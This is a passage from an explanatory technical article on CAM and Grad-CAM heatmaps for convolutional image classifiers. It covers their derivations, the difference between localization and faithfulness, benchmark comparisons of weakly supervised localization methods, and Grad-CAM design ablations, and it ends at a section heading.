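# Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM: locating the image regions behind a convolutional network's decision

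## Background: convolutional networks and maps of what they respond to

Class activation mapping (CAM) and gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) locate the parts of an image that support a decision by a convolutional neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition in the 2010s. Given a trained network, an image and a class such as "tabby cat", both methods produce a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers enlarged to cover the image, with high values where the image supports the network's score for that class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks with one particular arrangement of final layers, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to a much wider range of networks. People read the heatmaps both as a guide to where an object is and as an account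 of what the network relied on. These are different claims, but they are easy to confuse because they often agree.

### One image through a convolutional network

A convolutional network turns an image into a list of scores, one for each class it can recognize. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) described a typical network of the period. They trained it to tell 1,000 classes apart, using 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. The network takes as input a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel.

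The first layer contains 96 filters. A filter is a small block of learned weights, here 7 by 7 positions by three colors. The network places it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the 147 products. It then moves the filter two pixels and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the image. The sums form a grid, with large values where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets every negative sum to zero. The resulting grid is called a feature map, and its numbers are called activations. Each filter produces one feature map, so the layer's output has 96 feature maps, or channels. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighborhood, which shrinks the grids to 55 by 55.

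The next layer treats the 96 feature maps as if they were an image with 96 colors. In notation that follows Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, the activation at position $(i,j)$ of feature map $k$ is

$$A^k_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u}\sum_{h,w}\theta^k_{h,w,u}\, f^u_{\,ri+h,\;rj+w}\Big)$$

where $f^u$ is feature map $u$ of the previous layer, $\theta^k$ holds the weights of the filter and $r$ is the step length. The sum runs over every incoming feature map but only over a small window of positions.

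Deeper layers respond to more complicated patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and colored edges in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects such as keyboards in layer 5. One layer-5 feature map responded to the grass behind the objects rather than to the objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports results for VGG-16, a deeper network, trained to recognize scene categories such as kitchens and streets. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors, although the network was trained without object labels. The threshold for a match was low. The region that the airplane channel responded to and the airplanes in the reference images shared only 9 percent of the total area they covered together.

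In Zeiler and Fergus's network the last convolutional layer ends in 256 feature maps of 6 by 6. The network writes these 9,216 activations in one long row and feeds them to fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last of these layers produces one raw number $S_c$ for each class $c$. This is the class score, or logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one:

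$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

The probability of a class can therefore rise without new evidence for it if the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the class score instead of the probability, as do CAM and Grad-CAM.

### Where position survives and where it disappears

A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so if a dog moves left in the photograph, the activation for its face moves left in the feature map. Late feature maps therefore keep a rough layout of the image, but at low resolution, and each position draws on a wide area. A position's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared the receptive fields implied by a network's design with those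 they measured by covering small patches of images and recording the change in activation. The table gives their figures for a network trained on ImageNet, with each receptive field's size expressed as the side of a square in pixels.

| Layer | Channels | Size of each feature map | Receptive field by design | Receptive field as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling after layer 1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 18 |
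| Pooling after layer 2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 51 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60 |
| Pooling after layer 5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 70 |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 1 | whole image | – |

By the fifth layer, the measured receptive field is little more than a third as wide as the theoretical one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) offers a mathematical reason: influence within the field approaches a bell-shaped distribution, so the pixels near the middle account for most of it. This supports laying a late feature map over the photograph to read off positions, but doesn't guarantee that the positions are correct. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that one cell of an enlarged map covers far fewer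 pixels than its receptive field, and that training a classifier never requires a position to encode what lies directly beneath it. They can construct cases in which the enlarged map misses the pixels responsible for the decision, though they regard such cases as artificial.

The spatial layout is lost at the first fully connected layer, shown in the last row of the table. Each of its 4,096 outputs combines all 9,216 activations from all 36 positions, with a separate weight for each activation. The outputs no longer form a grid, and none of them corresponds to a place in the image. Position may still affect their values, since a snout in the top left corner is weighted differently from one in the middle. A late convolutional layer is the natural place to build a map because its channels already respond to objects and parts and its activations still have positions. However, it is difficult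 to work out how much each of its feature maps matters for a given class when several fully connected layers separate the maps from the class scores.

### Gradients of the class score

The gradient measures how much the class score changes when some other number in the network changes slightly. For a pixel value $x_{ij}$, the gradient is $\partial S_c/\partial x_{ij}$. If it equals 0.5, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.005. Similarly, $\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures the effect of a small change in the activation at position $(i,j)$ of feature map $k$. The gradient for a pixel depends on every layer of the network, while the gradient for an activation depends only on the layers after it.

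Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all of these numbers in one backward pass. It starts at the class score and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. The pass can stop at the chosen convolutional layer if only the gradients for its activations are needed, but it must continue to the image to obtain gradients for pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues justified the use of gradients by a linear approximation. Near a given image $I_0$, the class score behaves roughly like

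$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

and in a linear model the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. The approximation holds only for small changes, however. Deleting a dog's head from a photograph is a large change, and the gradient need not predict its effect.

### The maps available in 2015

When CAM appeared, researchers had three common ways to carry a signal back to the image and draw a map with one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the size of the input gradient, taking the largest of the three color values at each pixel. The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus starts from a chosen activation and runs the layers in reverse, using a record of where each maximum was to undo the pooling. Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, an ordinary backward pass that also discards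 negative gradients at every ReLU. It gave the cleanest pictures, with crisp outlines of eyes, ears and fur, although they noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

Clean-looking maps did not reliably distinguish one class from another. Selvaraju and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph, and the two maps were nearly identical. They also showed 43 online workers maps from images that contained two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. The workers answered correctly 53 percent of the time for the deconvolutional network and 44 percent for guided backpropagation, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

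Selvaraju and colleagues made the same criticism of the plain input gradient, but it does not hold there. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed all three kinds of map on VGG-16 for a photograph of a tabby cat, using the highest-scoring class and then randomly chosen classes. The input gradient changed greatly from class to class, while the other two maps hardly changed. So in 2015, the only pixel-level map of the three that depended strongly on the class was noisy, and the sharper maps were mostly the same whatever the class.

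Occlusion avoided both problems. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability meant that the network relied on the region the square covered. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". The experiments also showed that the strongest activations are not always the most important to the classification. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the side, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

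Occlusion takes more computation than an input gradient, because it needs a forward pass through the network for every position of the square, while the gradient needs one backward pass. The receptive field measurements in the table above used patches of 11 by 11 pixels, moved in steps of three pixels, and required about 5,000 altered copies of each image.

### Where the object is, and what the network used

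Much of the early interest in these maps came from researchers who wanted to locate objects by training only on image labels. Drawing a box around a train in a photograph takes longer than labeling the photograph "train". The ImageNet challenge, an annual competition, tested how well systems could locate objects. A system names up to five classes for an image and draws a box for each, and its answer is correct if a box with the right class overlaps the true box by at least 50 percent. Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 competition with boxes derived from input gradients and failed on 46.4 percent of the test images. The winner, which was trained on boxes, failed on 29.9 percent. Other methods that used only image-level labels existed by 2015, but Zhou and colleagues noted in the CAM paper that these needed many forward passes per image.

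A classifier trained only on image labels can learn to respond to what usually appears with an object rather than to the object itself. If nearly every photograph labeled "train" also shows tracks, a classifier that responds to the tracks will make few mistakes in training, and the labels provide no way to correct it. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, examined how often this confusion affects CAM maps. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they sorted the regions the maps marked into a few groups of similar appearance and had a person judge whether each group showed the object or something else. In 182 classes, at least one group showed something else, such as the water around a speedboat. Discarding those groups raised the share of correct boxes from 42 to 80 percent for speedboats and from 32 to 60 percent for snowmobiles.

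The marked patches of water did not show where the speedboat was, but they may well have shown what the network used, since water is good evidence for a speedboat. Localization is how closely a map matches the object a person would mark. Faithfulness is how well a map shows what the network used, whether or not that is the object. A map can do well on either and badly on the other. For example, if a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a map that neatly outlines the train has excellent localization but poor faithfulness.

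Localization scores therefore cannot stand in for faithfulness because, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, comparing a map with a box drawn by a person involves the image and the label, but not the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that assign importance to parts of an input, contains the same objection. Similarly, when a map highlights the tracks, a viewer cannot tell from the picture whether the mapping method has failed or has correctly exposed a fault in the classifier.

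Recent measurements show that a map's localization can improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumor in 3,064 scans. In one version they added a training term that rewards agreement between the Grad-CAM map of a scan and that of a flipped or cropped copy. The peak of the map then fell inside the tumor in 36 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent without the term. On three tests of faithfulness, which remove or restore parts of the scan in the order that the map ranks them, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed level. The study covers a single dataset and one network design, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is. Both versions classified more than 94 percent of the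 pituitary tumor scans correctly, but the peak of the map lay inside the tumor in fewer than 13 percent of them. Earlier work on the same scans had found that the type of tumor can be predicted from parts of the image outside it, so the maps may be highlighting evidence that the networks used.

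## Computing a class activation map with global average pooling

Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers between a network's last feature maps and its class scores. In their modified networks, a feature map affects a class score only through its average value, and a single weight sets how much that average counts toward the class. Adding up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight for a class, gives a heatmap for that class.

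### Replacing the fully connected layers

The averaging step came from *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013), which used it to reduce overfitting, where a network fits accidents of its training images and does worse on new ones. Lin and colleagues dropped the fully connected layers, gave the last convolutional layer one feature map per class, and fed the average of each map straight into the softmax. This averaging, called global average pooling, has no weights to learn. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network misclassified 10.41 percent of the test images. With a fully connected layer in place of the averaging, the error was 11.59 percent, or 10.88 percent when they also randomly switched off activations during training to limit overfitting. They remarked that each feature map can be read as a map of the network's confidence in one class.

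Zhou and colleagues kept global average pooling but added one linear layer between it and the softmax, so the number of feature maps does not have to match the number of classes.

1. Remove everything after the last convolutional layer, including the final pooling layer. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then yields feature maps of 14 by 14.
2. Add a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters of 3 by 3, then global average pooling, then one linear layer with an output for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
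3. Retrain the network on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, using only their class labels.
4. For a new image and a chosen class, multiply each of the 1,024 feature maps by the weight that connects its average to that class, and add up the products position by position.
5. Enlarge the resulting 14-by-14 grid to the size of the image.

One forward pass supplies the feature maps for every class, so a second class costs only another weighted sum.

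### Why the map adds up to the class score

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation at position $(i,j)$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ the number of positions (196 for a 14-by-14 grid) and $w^c_k$ the weight from the average of feature map $k$ to class $c$. The network first averages over positions and then takes a weighted sum over channels. Both steps are sums, so their order doesn't matter:

$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\Big)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij}$$

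The expression in the second pair of brackets is the class activation map,

$$M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

and the class score is its average. Each position therefore contributes a definite share of the score, $M^c_{ij}/Z$, and the shares leave nothing over. A bias, a constant added to each class score, would break the equality because it belongs to no position. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero after finding that it made little or no difference to classification.

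The original CAM paper describes the pooling as an average but writes it as a sum, without the factor $1/Z$, so that the values of the map add up directly to the class score. Later texts mostly divide by the number of positions, as Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) do in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. Dividing rescales the whole map by a constant and leaves the picture unchanged.

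Because the sums can be exchanged, a network that averages features and then classifies them gives the same scores as one that classifies every position separately and averages the results. CAM displays the scores for the separate positions. Choe and colleagues also point out that training uses the labels to correct only the average of these scores, not each one individually.

For example, suppose a network has two channels, each with a 2 by 2 feature map. Channel 1 has an activation of 4 at the top left, channel 2 has a 4 at the bottom right, and all other activations are zero. The weights for channels 1 and 2 are 2 and −1 for the class "cat", and −1 and 1.5 for "dog".

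| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Cat map | Dog map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both channels average 1, so the linear layer gives "cat" a score of 2 − 1 = 1 and "dog" a score of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. These scores are also the averages of the cat and dog maps. The bottom right corner lowers the cat score, so the cat map is negative there. With sum pooling and the same weights, the scores would be 4 and 2.

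The two maps come from the same activations and differ only in their weights. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. But classes that look alike can have very similar maps. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*, compared the map for the true class with the map for the highest-scoring wrong class on photographs of 40 human actions. They drew a square window from each map, and the overlap between the two windows averaged 64 percent of the total area they covered. The map for "writing on a book", for instance, also highlighted the hands of people cutting vegetables.

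A later variant, Finer-CAM, deals with this by mapping the difference between two class scores, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers. Evidence that counts equally for both classes cancels out. In the small example, the weights for "cat rather than dog" are 3 and −2.5, so the map has 12 at the top left and −10 at the bottom right. Its average is 0.5, which equals the gap between the two scores.

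Sorting a class's weights in the linear layer also ranks the channels for that class. Zhou and colleagues found that the highest-ranked channels for "Lakeland terrier" responded to dog faces and body fur, and those for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

A class activation map divides the class score exactly among positions in the last feature maps. It accounts only for the network's last step, so it does not divide the score among the image pixels those positions cover when the map is enlarged.

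### From heatmap to box

To compare CAM with other ways of locating objects, Zhou and colleagues had to turn each map into a box. They kept the positions with values above 20 percent of the map's maximum, took the largest connected region among them, and drew the smallest box around it. For the cat map above, the threshold is 1.6 and only the top left corner exceeds it. In the ImageNet test, they repeated this for the five highest-scoring classes, which gave five guesses per image.

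The table gives their error rates on the ImageNet validation images, in percent. Top-1 error allows one guess and top-5 error allows five. The last column is for boxes derived from the input gradient of the unmodified network, the method of Simonyan and colleagues.

| Network | Top-1 classification error, original | Top-1 classification error, modified for CAM | Top-5 localization error, CAM | Top-5 localization error, input gradient |
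|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 50.6 |
| VGG-16 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 45.1 | 51.5 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 52.6 |
| AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers | – | 44.9 | 49.5 | – |

On GoogLeNet and VGG-16, CAM beats the input gradient by more than six points. On AlexNet, an older and smaller network, the advantage almost disappears, and with a single guess CAM does worse, with an error of 67.2 percent against 65.2. A correct guess needs both the right class and the right box, so the accuracy AlexNet lost when it was modified probably explains part of CAM's weaker result.

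On the separate test images, GoogLeNet with CAM had a top-5 error of 42.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues lowered this to 37.1 percent by changing the five guesses to a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and one loose box for the third. They called this remarkably close to the 34.2 percent of an AlexNet trained on boxes, but the comparison favors CAM because GoogLeNet is the stronger classifier. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes reached 26.7 percent, and they acknowledged that CAM was still far behind it. Their rule for choosing the guesses also depended partly on box labels, since they adopted it after seeing that it helped on the validation images, for which they had the true boxes.

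### What the design choices cost and gain

A grid can also be reduced to one number by taking its maximum. Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015) did this in *Is object localization for free?*, also training a network on image labels alone. Their network predicted the approximate locations of objects but not their extents. Zhou and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. Under max pooling, only the highest value affects the score, so once a dog's head scores well, training does not push the network to raise the values over its body. Under average pooling, evidence at any position raises the score, and low values reduce it.

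"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" compares the two kinds of pooling by training the modified GoogLeNet with each. The classification errors were nearly equal, 35.0 percent with average pooling and 35.6 percent with max pooling. The top-5 localization error was 43.0 percent with average pooling and 45.3 percent with max pooling. This supports the argument for averaging, but the gain is modest, and a map from the max-pooled network still located objects better than the input gradient did.

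The resolution of the map may matter more. The original GoogLeNet already ends in global average pooling, so CAM works on the unmodified network, but its last feature maps are only 7 by 7, and each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Removing the last layers gives a 14 by 14 grid in which each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The top-5 localization error fell from 49.3 to 43.0 percent, although the shortened network classified less accurately. The shortened network also had the new layer of 1,024 filters, so the finer grid may not account for all of the improvement in localization.

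CAM requires modifying and retraining the network, which can reduce its accuracy. Top-1 classification error rose by 2.2 points for VGG-16, 3.1 for GoogLeNet and 8.5 for AlexNet, which had relied most on its fully connected layers. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's increase to 2.3 points. Zhou and colleagues put the usual loss at 1 to 2 percent, which fits their top-5 figures better than their top-1 figures. Retraining also makes CAM less suitable for explaining a network already in use, because the maps describe the new network and the old one may have relied on other evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to work without modifying or retraining the network.

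### Cropping birds

A class activation map can also improve classification. Zhou and colleagues tested this on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that often differ only in small details. They left the modified GoogLeNet unchanged, trained a new linear classifier on its 1,024 averages, and used the new classifier's weights to draw the maps. The classifier identified the species correctly in 63.0 percent of whole photographs. They then cropped each photograph to the box from its map, recomputed the averages and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose to 67.8 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for crops based on boxes drawn by people.

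The boxes were often inaccurate. Only 41.0 percent overlapped the true box by at least half, compared with 5.5 percent expected by chance. Evidently a crop can be useful without containing the whole bird, as long as it keeps the details that distinguish the species.

Rosenfeld and Ullman repeated the cropping several times, centering a smaller window on the peak of the current map at each stage. Adding up the scores from all stages raised accuracy on the same birds from 65.7 to 73.5 percent without retraining the convolutional layers. Using a single classifier for all stages, instead of a separate one for each, brought almost no improvement. They reached 84.5 percent by training the network further and adding features from the original VGG-16.

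### The most telling part of the object

The poor bird boxes illustrate the most common objection to CAM, which is that it marks the part of an object that best identifies the class and misses the rest. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, the maps for hens and briards (a breed of sheepdog) center on the head, and the map for a barbell centers on the plates. A classifier that recognizes a hen by its head gains little from responding to the tail. The objection applies only to using CAM for localization, since a map that covers just the head is faithful if the network relied on the head.

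This is a weakness for locating objects, and between 2017 and 2019 several groups tried to fix it. Most hid part of the evidence during training so that the network had to learn from the rest of the object. Hide-and-Seek blanks out random squares of the image. ACoL adds a second classifying branch and erases from its input the region that the first branch scores highest, while ADL erases strong regions without a second branch. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes the labels to match. SPG instead trains the network on rough object masks derived from its own activations. Published top-1 localization accuracy rose from 43.6 to 48.7 percent on ImageNet and from 49.4 to 62.3 percent on birds.

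Bae et al. (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, looked for the cause in how CAM itself pools, weights and thresholds. They proposed leaving low activations out of the average, setting negative weights to zero, and choosing the threshold by percentile instead of as a share of the maximum, and reported the best results of the time on three datasets. However, setting negative weights to zero breaks the additive property. In the small example, the cat map would become 8 and 0 and average 2, while the class score would still be 1.

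### Testing the successors on equal terms

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that most of the published progress was not real. "Weakly supervised" means that the training labels name the object but do not show where it is. The paper identified two flaws in the comparisons.

One problem was the fixed threshold of 20 percent. A method that spreads high values more evenly over the object produces larger boxes at that threshold and so scores better, but CAM's more peaked map may produce equally good boxes at a lower threshold. The other problem was hidden use of box labels. The newer methods have settings, such as how much of the image to erase, and some researchers had chosen these by checking localization on the test images, which requires box labels.

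They also argued that some tuning on boxes is unavoidable, because image labels alone do not define the task. Suppose a map shows exactly how probable the class is given what each patch contains. A threshold can separate a duck from its background only if every part of the duck is at least as strong evidence as every part of the background. For the feet and the water, this requires

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}\ge 1$$

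Photographs of ducks tend to show plenty of water and few feet, so the ratio can fall below 1. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then includes the water too. Photographs of water without ducks would help, since they make water weaker evidence of a duck. A ratio below 1 is the general condition for the problem that Kolesnikov and Lampert found with speedboats.

Every method received the same small set of images with boxes or outlines for choosing its settings: ten per class for ImageNet, about five for birds and 25 for OpenImages. Each method had 30 random tries at its settings on each of three network designs, and was then scored at its best possible threshold. The test supplied the correct class, so classification errors could not affect the result. The extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, tested the network from the end of training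 instead of from its best point, and used stricter measures for ImageNet and birds. The table gives averages over the three collections and three designs. These averages mix scores for boxes with scores for individual pixels, so only the differences between rows mean much.

| Method | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| ACoL | 62.9 | 60.8 |
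| SPG | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| ADL | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| CutMix | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| Network trained directly on the few annotated images | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| Blob in the center of every image | 52.3 | 50.5 |

No successor beat CAM by more than 0.2 points in the first version, and none beat it in the extended one. A simple network trained directly on the few annotated images did much better than all these methods, so Choe and colleagues suggested training on such annotations when they are available. The margin was smallest on ImageNet, where the network needed eight to ten annotated images per class to overtake CAM in the first version.

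The equal terms included equal training time, which may have put methods that need longer training at a disadvantage. For example, ADL on VGG-16 reached 39.2 percent top-1 localization on birds, against a published 52.4, and Choe and colleagues attribute the gap to their shorter training. Even so, the published gains did not reliably indicate the quality of the maps.

The extended version also blurred pixel-level maps and tested them as locators on OpenImages. CAM scored 60.5, compared with 54.8 for the input gradient, 54.2 for guided backpropagation and 46.7 for the central blob.

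Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, objected that this protocol still relies on boxes that a real user would not have. On bird images, they found that localization peaks early in training and then declines while classification is still improving, so the network that classifies best tends to localize poorly. When they chose among trained networks by classification accuracy alone, CAM's share of correct boxes on ImageNet fell from 64 to about 46 percent. Using rough boxes generated by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, restored the share to 64 percent without human annotation.

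### CAM-based localization in 2025 and 2026

The finding that no method beat CAM applies to the convolutional methods of 2017 to 2019. Newer methods do beat it, mostly by using transformers, networks that relate all patches of an image to one another instead of sliding small filters over it. The best method in the tests by Murtaza and colleagues was SAT, a transformer method from 2023. It got 70.1 percent of boxes right on ImageNet, compared with 64.1 percent for CAM, and 92.1 percent on birds, compared with 70.4 percent for CAM.

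By 2026 the gap was wider. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) used a transformer that had learned from 142 million unlabeled images, left it unchanged, and trained a small add-on to separate objects from background. Given the correct class, it drew a correct box for 77.9 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 59.0 percent for CAM on VGG-16. When the system also had to name the class, the figures were 65.5 and 42.8 percent. Much of that difference may come from the network and its far larger training set, since the comparison doesn't include CAM on a modern network. *TriLite*'s maps come from a branch separate from the classifier and don't depend on the class, so they can show where an object is but, unlike CAM's, can't divide a class score among regions.

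*Pro2SAM* (2025) uses the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects of any kind, and reports more complete regions and tighter boxes than an advanced CAM variant. It also argues that 50 percent overlap is too lenient a standard for precise localization.

Incomplete coverage remains a problem for methods close to CAM. Cai (2025) introduced a new variant in *Region-CAM* to address it, and the variant reached 51.7 percent top-1 localization on ImageNet. Sabaghi and Oramas say that the problem "still largely persists" despite many attempts to solve it.

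CAM is still used as a baseline and as a component. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) draws its boxes for birds from CAM maps on VGG-16 and scores them with the measure from the extended study by Choe and colleagues. Eshghi and colleagues describe a large body of work that uses the maps as rough first masks for training segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Users in that work judge the maps by the masks they lead to.

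## Computing a Grad-CAM map in other convolutional networks

CAM takes its channel weights from the linear layer that follows global average pooling. A network that ends in several fully connected layers has no such weights. Grad-CAM computes substitute weights from the gradient of the class score, so it works without changing the network. The rest of the calculation is almost the same in both methods, which multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the products.

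### From image to map

Selvaraju and colleagues build the map as follows.

1. Run the image through the network once and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, normally the last, after its ReLU. In VGG-16 these are 512 grids of 14 by 14.
2. Choose a class $c$ and take its class score $S_c$, before the softmax. It need not be the class with the highest score.
3. Backpropagate from $S_c$ to the chosen layer, starting with 1 for class $c$ and 0 for every other class. This gives one gradient per activation, or 100,352 numbers in VGG-16.
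4. Average the gradients over all positions of each feature map. The 512 averages are the channel weights.
5. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the products position by position.
6. Set negative totals to zero.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with blends of their neighbors.

With $Z$ for the number of positions, step 4 is

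$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The channel weight $\alpha^c_k$ is the average effect on the class score of a slight increase at one position of feature map $k$. It is positive if more activation in that map tends to raise the score and negative if it tends to lower it. Steps 5 and 6 are

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The map is high wherever the feature maps that raise the class score are active. Each feature map has a single weight for all positions, so the spatial layout comes entirely from the forward pass, and the gradients determine only the weights. Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, far less computation than occlusion.

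### Why the map equals CAM after global average pooling

Suppose the network does end in global average pooling and one linear layer with weights $w^c_k$. Its class score is

$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

Each activation appears in this sum exactly once, multiplied by $w^c_k/Z$. Its gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

at every position, and the average over positions is the same number, so $\alpha^c_k=w^c_k/Z$. The weighted sum of the feature maps is then $M^c_{ij}/Z$, the class activation map divided by a constant. Rescaling the map for display removes the constant. The only remaining difference is the ReLU, which the original CAM does not apply. The main text of the Grad-CAM paper states the result as $\alpha^c_k=w^c_k$, and its appendix supplies the missing factor.

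The earlier example with two channels and four positions confirms this. The weights for "cat" were 2 and −1, so the gradients are 0.5 everywhere in channel 1 and −0.25 everywhere in channel 2. Multiplying these gradients by the activations of 4 gives +2 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, a quarter of the CAM values of 8 and −4. These add up to the cat score of 1. The ReLU then sets the −1 to zero, so the final map no longer adds up to the score.

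Averaging the gradient is exact here because the gradient is the same at every position and does not depend on the activations. The average therefore discards nothing, and it holds for large changes in the activations as well as small ones. Neither condition is generally met when several fully connected layers follow the feature maps. These layers give each position its own weight, so the gradient varies across a feature map. The ReLUs between them also switch units on and off as the activations change, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes.

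Averaging the gradients can hide a region that the network used. Suppose a single 2 by 2 feature map has a 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and the class score is the top left activation minus the bottom right one. The score is 4, and all of it comes from the top left corner. The gradients are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. Averaging can also highlight regions that the network did not use. A later method, HiResCAM, avoids this second error by skipping the average.

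### The ReLU and the treatment of gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues tested several alternatives by using the maps to draw boxes on the ImageNet validation images. The table gives the top-1 localization error, in percent.

| Version | Top-1 localization error |
|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19 |
| Largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average | 59.96 |
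| Backward pass with the guided backpropagation rule | 59.14 |
| Backward pass with the deconvolutional network's rule | 83.95 |

Removing the ReLU raises the localization error by 15.3 points. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values tend to mark other classes in the image, so suppressing them leaves a cleaner region. Part of the increase could also come from the way boxes are drawn. If the cat map of 2, 0, 0 and −1 is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two zeros become 0.33. That exceeds a threshold of 15 percent of the maximum, so the box grows to include positions with no evidence for the cat.

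The negative values mark regions that lower the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues map these regions by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging, and they call the result a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the counterfactual map for "cat" is zero at the top left and 1 at the bottom right, where the dog is.

Two versions score slightly better than the standard one, but both are worse at telling classes apart. With absolute gradients, the cat weights become 0.5 and 0.25, and the cat map has a 1 in the dog's corner. This hardly lowers the score because most ImageNet photographs show objects of only one class. The guided rule, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gains half a point but makes maps for different classes more alike. The table gives good reason to keep the ReLU and to avoid the deconvolutional rule, which passes back positive signals whether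 or not the units were active. It doesn't give enough reason to choose among the other four versions, because their scores are too close and the test is too insensitive to class.

### Which layer to use

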